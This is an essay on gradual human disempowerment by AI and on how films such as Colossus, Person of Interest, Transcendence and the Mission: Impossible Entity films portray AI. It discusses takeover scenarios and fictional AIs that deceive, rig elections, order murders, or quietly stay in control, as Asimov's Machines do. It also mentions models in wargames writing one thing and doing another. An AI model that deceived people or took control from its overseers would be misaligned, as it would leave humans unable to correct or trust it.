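Plenty of evidence shows that institutions are adopting AI. The Australian Government's *risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) says that organisations are rapidly deploying AI agents. Some governments have also announced roles for AI in their own work. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, though the official decree made Rama himself responsible for it. The United Arab Emirates announced the same year that it would use AI to help write and amend laws.

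A less eye-catching American trial is closer to the benefits example. Since January 2026, private companies in six states have used AI to help check some treatments before the health programme Medicare will pay for them. The companies receive a share of the money they save. A human clinician has to approve any refusal, so the important facts are how long clinicians spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software.

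Adoption figures don't show whether people have lost control to AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers who let AI write all their code may have lost control of their work, or may simply be getting more done. The post suggests also interviewing the people who use the AI.

The evidence about individuals is better. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found people treating the AI as an authority and asking it for complete scripts for personal decisions, which they then appeared to follow word for word. Among conversations on which users had given feedback, those with the potential to disempower the user became more common over time, but the researchers could not tell why. A person who lets a chatbot write a message to a partner hasn't changed how any institution works, and can ignore the chatbot next time.

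Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known failure of automated public decision-making, though it used no AI. From 2015, it estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and sent many of them demands for money they did not owe. Journalists, campaigners and a court case forced the government to abandon the method in 2019, and the next year it promised to refund A$721 million. People could still reverse an automated decision, but doing so took about four years and relied on courts and newspapers run by humans.

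### Would the people at the top let it happen?

The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he agrees that people will stop earning wages. But if AIs earn no wages either, all the income will go to whoever owns the shares, and governments could tax anything AIs do earn. Most people might end up powerless, but the people who run the leading companies and states would not.

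Those leaders would have strong reasons to protect their own position, and an honest AI could warn them that they were about to lose it. Davidson therefore thinks that the convincing versions of the argument either depend on AI with the wrong goals or end with a few humans holding all the power. He guesses that both are ten times more likely than a future in which engineers have learned to align AI but everyone loses power anyway. He adds that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI might be good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent.

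Defenders of the argument reply that owning something on paper is different from controlling it. For example, Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King can't spend the revenue. The example is weaker than it looks, because English kings lost that power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution rather than gradually.

Their point about competition is stronger. If one company tells its AI to make the company as powerful as possible by next week, and a rival gives its AI the same order but adds that humans must stay in charge, the first company will probably win because it has more options. Davidson replies that only a few states and companies matter at the frontier, and they could agree not to compete in this way.

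He also expects a slow problem to give people time to understand it and respond. That depends on whether the warning signs stay visible. In the benefits office, the automated appeals removed the complaints from which the minister would have learned that something was wrong.

Other critics question how these scenarios portray society. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that they show people sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects rival movements, political conflict and sudden changes of direction, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives, because people act on what they think is coming. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions whether today's institutions serve people as well as Kulveit and colleagues assume. If they don't, the feedback meant to correct them may already be weak.

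Davidson and Jedlička both make the slow route look more like a film. Davidson's account includes people at the top who benefit and might deserve the blame, and Jedlička's includes crowds in the street. A realistic film about the slow route could therefore have villains and heroes, though most of them would be human.

### What the four works have instead

| What the plots rely on | Example | In the slower accounts |
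|---|---|---|
| One mind | Will Caster runs everything at his desert site | Thousands of systems with different owners |
| A sudden awakening | The Entity stops obeying its makers during a test | Years of small improvements |
| A clear enemy | Samaritan orders murders | Managers and officials who each have a sensible reason |
| Secrecy | Samaritan rigs an election | Public contracts and proud announcements |
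| A handful of heroes | Hunt's team traps the Entity on a drive | Laws, budgets and agreements between rivals |

Ethan Hunt could not help at the benefits ministry. If he destroyed its computers, disabled people would go without money until the ministry bought new ones.

*Colossus* comes closest to the slow accounts in its opening, because the American government chooses to give up control and is proud of it. But the President hands over everything in one ceremony, and the consequences begin almost immediately. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how the same choice could be made gradually. Commanders compare human operators with faster and perhaps cheaper AI, and refusing the AI starts to look irresponsible. Each purchase makes operations harder for people to follow. The paper suggests an unusual remedy, which is for each country to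 insist that its enemies keep humans in control.

Samaritan's reshaping of society is the other partial exception. In "The Cold War", a fourth-season episode of *Person of Interest*, it nearly eliminates crime in New York for a day, and the public has no reason to object. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect an AI-run state to look efficient, with less crime and better services, while citizens lose the ability to influence it. But Samaritan does this to draw out the Machine, and it causes chaos the next day to make its point. It has a plan and employs assassins, and destroying it largely ends the problem.

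### Asimov's machines

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, is much closer to the slow route. Four great computers called the Machines plan the world economy. War and unemployment have ended. The Machines have no armies, and people are free to ignore their advice, though those who ignore it tend to do worse.

Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, is worried about small errors. A steel company has produced too much, a canal in Mexico is behind schedule, and mercury mines in Spain are in difficulty. The Machines should not make such mistakes, and when he asks them why they did, they reply that the matter admits of no explanation. Nobody can check their work either, because mathematicians built a brain to help design a better brain and repeated this ten times, so no human can follow the result.

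Byerley suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a movement that opposes the Machines, and wants to ban the group. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him not to bother, because the Machines already know which executives disobey them and allow for it. The Machines make the errors deliberately, and keep them just large enough to move the Society's members out of important jobs. One man loses his post and another his business, but nobody is seriously hurt. The Machines must protect humanity, and have concluded that they can do so only by staying in charge. Byerley finds this horrible, while Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

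The story has no battle or escape, and the head of the world government learns from production figures that he has lost control. It differs from *Gradual Disempowerment* in that the Machines know what they are doing and mean well. Critch's companies have no common purpose, so a leader like Byerley would have no one to question and no one like Calvin to explain the plan.

### Why films seldom tell it

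Critch suggests looking for causes outside "the default 'cast' of agents" that people use in stories about the future. Screenwriters can hardly do that, because they tell stories through characters. An audience can follow a man who wants a key much more easily than the pressure on a company to cut costs. Christiano's slow failure also lacks the moment that a thriller usually builds up to, when everyone realises what has happened.

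Pixar's *WALL·E* (2008) shows both the appeal and the difficulty of the subject. Its humans have let machines do everything for them for about 700 years, though no machine forced them to, and can now barely walk. But the film also gives the ship an autopilot that secretly follows an old order to keep people away from Earth, and the captain struggles to his feet and switches it off.

Television has more time than film, and Russell T Davies's *Years and Years* (2019) follows a Manchester family for about 15 years. One of them, an accountant, loses her job to AI. In the last episode, the grandmother tells the family that the state of the country is their own fault. One of her examples is automated supermarket checkouts, which people disliked but used anyway because they no longer had to look the cashier in the eye. Her speech is probably the best on television about gradual disempowerment. The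 family then exposes a prime minister's secret camps, which gives the story a clear enemy.

A film could avoid most of the difficulty by following one person harmed by the system. Ken Loach's *I, Daniel Blake* (2016), which won the top prize at Cannes, is about a carpenter with a heart condition who is refused a sickness benefit and tries to appeal. He spends much of the film on hold, filling in online forms and talking to staff who say that the decision isn't theirs. The film contains no AI, but a writer could add one without changing much of the plot.

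## What do the makers add so that viewers can see the AI?

Bank transfers and stolen passwords are hard to film, so the makers of all four works added a visual compromise, which is a face, voice, object or human villain that lets viewers see or hear an AI that has no body. This helps viewers follow the story, but it can also give them a wrong idea of what such an AI would be like.

### Colossus learns to speak

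For much of *Colossus*, the computer communicates only in writing. Its messages appear in capital letters on a display in the control room, where everyone present can read them together. Later, its cameras in Forbin's home turn to follow him, so viewers can tell what it is watching.

Colossus then designs a speech synthesiser for itself. Paul Frees, better known for cartoon roles such as Boris Badenov in *Rocky and Bullwinkle*, provides the voice. It is flat and metallic, and hardly changes whether Colossus is discussing Forbin's daily routine or a massacre. Colossus uses it to announce that it has merged with Guardian, which leaves the audience with one computer to follow instead of two. The voice also speeds up the drama, because Colossus can interrupt a conversation instead of waiting for someone to read its orders.

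The computers around the actors were real. Control Data Corporation, an American manufacturer, reportedly lent the studio $4.8 million worth of equipment free, more than twice the film's $2 million budget. The company's name is easy to read on the cabinets. The crew reportedly fitted the sound stage with seven gas heaters and five dehumidifiers, covered the machines when they were off camera, and kept coffee and cigarettes away from them. Viewers see none of this upkeep, and the fictional computer runs in a sealed mountain that no technician can enter.

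Senses of Cinema compares the look of Colossus to that of the vast computer the alien Krell left behind in *Forbidden Planet* (1956). Halls full of machinery came to look dated as computers shrank to fit on desks and in pockets, but they look less so now that leading AI models run in enormous data centres, one of which the company xAI has named Colossus.

### The boxes in Person of Interest

*Person of Interest* often shows its characters as the Machine sees them, through street and security cameras, with a box around each person. Most people get a white box. A yellow one marks someone who knows about the Machine, and a red one marks a threat. Regular viewers soon learn the colours without explanation. Footage from Samaritan, another AI, has different markers and lettering, so viewers can tell at once which AI is watching. Mary McNamara, reviewing the first episode for the Los Angeles Times,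 called the surveillance graphics "very cool".

The boxes resemble the output of real software. For each object it detects in a video frame, a typical object-detection program returns a label such as "person", four numbers that give the position of a box, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The program doesn't need to draw the box. Programmers add that step so that people can check the results, so the series is showing what a human operator would see. In the story, there shouldn't be an operator, because Finch built the Machine as a sealed system that even the government can't look inside.

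In the episode "If-Then-Else", the Machine simulates different plans. When it runs short of time, it simplifies the simulation, and the characters speak descriptions of their lines instead of the lines themselves. One says, "Funny yet insightful retort." The joke is also a fair picture of prediction, since a program that models a person has to leave out most of the person.

The series still needs someone to speak for each AI. At first, the Machine talks over payphones in words taken from recordings of many people, so it sounds like no one in particular. Later it speaks mainly through Root, and after she dies in the final season it adopts her voice. Finch then has to take advice from a program that sounds like his dead friend. This is moving, but it makes the Machine seem much more like a person than the payphone messages did.

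Samaritan speaks through a boy called Gabriel Hayward. Threats from a child are unsettling, and using a child also makes it clearer that the ideas are Samaritan's. Greer, Samaritan's adult representative, has ambitions of his own, so viewers can't always tell whether an idea is his or Samaritan's. A young boy is unlikely to have his own plans for reshaping society. The Entity's spokesman in the *Mission: Impossible* films is also called Gabriel, the name of the angel who carries God's messages in the Bible and the Quran.

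### A film star inside the computer

The copy of Will Caster in *Transcendence* first appears through a line of text, in which it asks whether anyone is there. It soon gets Johnny Depp's voice and face, and the face then appears on screens all over the desert site.

Money was probably one reason for this. The Hollywood Reporter said before filming that Depp would get $20 million against 15 percent of the film's gross. A studio that pays an actor that much will want people to see him, and his character, Will, loses his original body early on. By contrast, Stanley Chase, the producer of *Colossus*, insisted on a relative unknown as Forbin when others had Charlton Heston or Gregory Peck in mind, and the computer needed only a voice actor.

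Depp's face also matters to the plot. Evelyn and the viewers both have to decide whether the program is still her husband, and a familiar face makes them more inclined to believe it is. If the program had appeared only as text, viewers might have sided with Max Waters, who doubts it from the start.

According to Senses of Cinema, Evelyn eventually rejects her husband's bodiless state because she feels it invades her privacy. The film's makers seem almost as uncomfortable with it, since they keep giving Will new bodies. He speaks through the workers he has treated. His microscopic particles, which a real camera could not pick up one by one, rise from the ground in streams. Finally, he grows a copy of his old body, which allows Depp to appear in person in the last scene.

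By then the film has largely stopped treating the face as a possible deception. Waters says in the closing narration that Will did everything so that he and Evelyn could be together, which gives little support to the suspicion that the program was only imitating him.

### How the Entity got its eye

In 2018, McQuarrie and Tom Cruise, who produces the films and plays Ethan Hunt, discussed using technology as a villain. They hesitated, and McQuarrie later recalled telling Cruise that the idea would have been "too intellectual for most people", according to Gizmodo.

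Nicholas Hoult joined the cast as a human villain in January 2020, before the story was settled. He left after the pandemic disrupted production, and by May Esai Morales had replaced him. In Dark Horizons' *Hoult's Exit Changed Up "Dead Reckoning"*, McQuarrie says that neither Gabriel nor the present form of the Entity existed when the story began. Morales is about Cruise's age, so their characters could share a past, which helped lead the writers to the plot they used.

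The idea of dangerous technology came before either character, but the film had a part for a human antagonist before it had the Entity. Gabriel may be there as much because an action film needs a human villain as because an AI is hard to show. Hunt would probably have fought a man on top of the train even if the threat had not been an AI.

The design company Territory Studio created the Entity's image. Territory Studio's *Mission Impossible* describes how the designers started with curves and strings and ended with a mass of particles and code fragments around a pulsing iris. They wanted to convey "an almost incalculable vastness of data", according to the studio's *The Entity*. But audiences have known computers with eyes at least since HAL, whose "calm red lens" is mentioned in The Conversation's article on eyes in film, and most people will probably see an eye in the finished image before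 they see any data.

McQuarrie originally made the Entity's image red and gave it a twitch. Friends and family who saw an early cut said it looked like the Eye of Sauron in *The Lord of the Rings*. He disagreed, because he remembered Sauron's eye as motionless, but then he watched those films again and changed the Entity to blue. Dark Horizons' *McQuarrie Talks Changing M:I-7’s Entity* (2023) reports that the change had an unexpected benefit, because he could bring out the blue in white projections already in the film and make the Entity seem to be everywhere.

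The director Edgar Wright, who saw a late cut, asked whether the Entity could have its own sound. McQuarrie thought it already did. He checked and found that the sound accompanied the Entity's effects throughout the film but was missing whenever its image was on screen. He added a sound for the image very late in production.

Other signs of the Entity are less like a character. The opening titles usually show a burning fuse, but Filmograph, which designed this sequence, used sideways glitches in the footage to hint at the Entity. Territory Studio inverted the colours on a satellite map in Venice to show that something had hijacked it. Viewers can understand these signs instantly, but they are misleading about real intrusions. Distortion on a screen more often comes from a fault such as a bad cable, and a competent intruder would try to leave the picture looking normal, as Stuxnet did at the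 Iranian uranium plant.

The false Benji on the team's radio is a better solution, because the Entity can speak in Simon Pegg's voice and doesn't need one of its own. Flicks' *Dead Reckoning Part One has a truly great modern villain* says the scene captures a fear that people can no longer trust their eyes and ears. The scene also shows the AI through something it does, and real fraudsters already imitate voices in much the same way.

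### A villain with a grudge and something to steal

Gabriel supplies the feelings that the Entity lacks. SlashFilm's *Dead Reckoning's Big Bad Is A Different (And Timely) Kind Of Adversary* notes that the Entity doesn't seem to care about Hunt, whereas Gabriel has a history with him. Morales told ThePrint that his job was "to terrify" and he drew on what scared him. McQuarrie filmed more of the two men's past for *The Final Reckoning* but cut it, so their grudge remains rather vague.

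The two-part key gives everyone something to chase. It is small enough to steal from a pocket, as Grace and Ethan both do, and the audience can see who has it. The Conversation, in an article on the film's old technology, remarks that Hunt has to find a literal key to the AI. In the sequel, the module from the submarine serves the same purpose. The script connects it with the Rabbit's Foot, the object everyone wanted in *Mission: Impossible III* (2006), which that film never explained. Screenwriters call such an object a MacGuffin, a thing whose nature matters less than the characters' desire for it.

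Old machines also let the makers show a struggle over software through stunts. The characters in the sequel fight in biplanes because the planes aren't connected to the internet, according to BFI's *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*. Flicks' *From dread to déjà vu* criticizes the sequel for spending so much time on these "analogue adventures" when it had raised serious questions about AI. The complaint is reasonable, but many more people would have been disappointed by a Cruise film without a dangerous stunt.

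### What each device gets wrong

Most of the devices fall into four kinds.

| Kind of device | Examples | What viewers learn | False belief it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice or face | Frees's voice, Depp on the screens, the Entity's eye | The AI is present and paying attention | It is a single mind with human motives |
| Human spokesman | Root, Gabriel Hayward, the Entity's Gabriel | What the AI wants | It shares its spokesman's feelings and loyalties |
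| Physical object | Colossus's halls of computers, the key, the module, Will's particles | Where its power comes from | There is one thing to seize or destroy |
| The AI's own view | Labelled boxes, simulations | What the AI knows | It sees everything and labels it correctly |

The glitches in the Entity films don't fit neatly into any row, since they show interference and not the AI itself.

A single face is particularly misleading for the Entity. According to Looper's *Mission: Impossible 7*, the first film explains that the Entity is a network of AIs, with several personalities working as one. Viewers hear this once but see the eye repeatedly, so they are more likely to remember the eye. A film about the attack on Hugging Face by some 700 OpenAI agents would have the same problem, because a single eye would suggest a mastermind that did not exist and 700 would be hard to follow.

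Showing an AI as an eye also implies that it looks at one thing at a time. When Sauron's eye turns away, the hobbits can move. A program with access to 10,000 cameras can process all their footage at once if it has enough computers, so there may be no moment when a person can cross the street unseen.

The false belief about keys has more practical consequences. Someone who thinks an AI has one point of control will want a trusted person to hold it. People then argue about who that person should be, as the officials do in *Dead Reckoning*, and overlook the possibility that nobody can control the AI or that thousands of people have copies of it.

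Spokesmen are the least misleading of the first three kinds, because an AI without a body would need people. The films go wrong mainly by making the spokesman too important. A real AI might have hundreds of helpers, most of them as dull as the typists in "Zero Day", and losing any one of them would hardly matter. *The Final Reckoning* partly corrects this, since Gabriel has already lost his job as spokesman and the Entity carries on without him.

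### Do viewers need this much help?

The makers have a good defence, because an audience can't fear something it doesn't understand. Erik Jendresen, who wrote both Entity films with McQuarrie, says in Creative Screenwriting's *Erik Jendresen Talks Mission Impossible 7* that the threat was abstract, a fear of no longer knowing what is real, and the writers had to find a way to express it on film. He also says that an idea nobody has met before has to be explained.

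The editing of *The Final Reckoning* supports him. McQuarrie first tried telling the story out of order, which failed. Putting the scenes back in order also failed, because the characters kept discussing the Entity before viewers knew what it was. According to TheWrap's *After ‘Dead Reckoning’ Criticism*, he then made a new opening in which a voice-over explains the Entity. ScreenCrush adds that he filmed Ethan's confrontation with it two days before the edit was final. In that scene, Ethan gets into a pod and the Entity shows him a nuclear war.

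This is good evidence that viewers needed an explanation, because an expensive film did not work until it had one. It is much weaker evidence that they needed an eye or a personal enemy, because a plainly worded voice-over solved the problem. Changing a colour and adding a sound also made the Entity easier to notice without making it look more human.

People can see a character in almost anything that moves with apparent purpose. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, and many saw a fight or a chase. An audience might therefore find a moving cursor or a row of traffic lights menacing, though it would be harder to hold their attention that way for nearly three hours.

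*Person of Interest* averaged about 14 million American viewers per episode in its first season, when its AI, the Machine, did not yet have a spokesman or a regular voice. This is encouraging evidence that a series can draw a large audience without these additions. But most of those people were probably watching a crime series with an unusual source of tips, and they could enjoy Reese's fights without thinking much about the AI behind them.

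Box-office figures don't settle the question, because a film can fail for too many other reasons, including a bad script. *Colossus* did badly with a little-known lead, but so did *Transcendence* with one of the most famous faces in the world. *Transcendence* took $103 million against a budget of $100–150 million, and cinemas keep a large share of ticket sales.

### Which work distorts least?

The surveillance view in *Person of Interest* is the best device in the four works. It shows an AI sorting data, and much of the time it gives viewers no face to attach a personality to. It also shows something true about power, since the person in the box usually doesn't know anyone is watching.

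The red boxes in *Person of Interest* make the AI look too reliable, because they nearly always mean danger. A realistic display for a large city might put red boxes around about 80 innocent people for every killer, and Reese would have to guess which one was the killer. That uncertainty could make a good episode, but it probably couldn't sustain all 103 episodes of the series.

The view also shows what the Machine knows much better than what it does. Boxes can't show how a company hires typists or how an invented man buys payphones, so the series uses ordinary office scenes for that. This may be the right choice, since an AI that works through people can be shown by filming those people.

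*Colossus* comes second because of its written messages. Typed text, which looked like a limitation of old computers in 1970, is now one of the main ways people deal with AI. It can be misleading, though, because viewers tend to take what a machine writes as what it intends. The models in Payne's nuclear wargames, for example, could write one thing and do another. Colossus is mostly blunt about its demands, but it says nothing while it watches the conspirators tamper with its missiles.

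In the Entity films, the forged voice is an excellent device, the eye is a poor one, and the key misleads viewers about control. *Transcendence* is the most misleading, because it raises the question of whether a familiar face proves anything but ends up treating the face as the man. McQuarrie may have accidentally come closest to a realistic device in the cut that Wright saw, where the sound accompanied only the Entity's effects. People would probably notice a real AI of this kind through its effects too, such as a failed payment or an open door that should have been locked.
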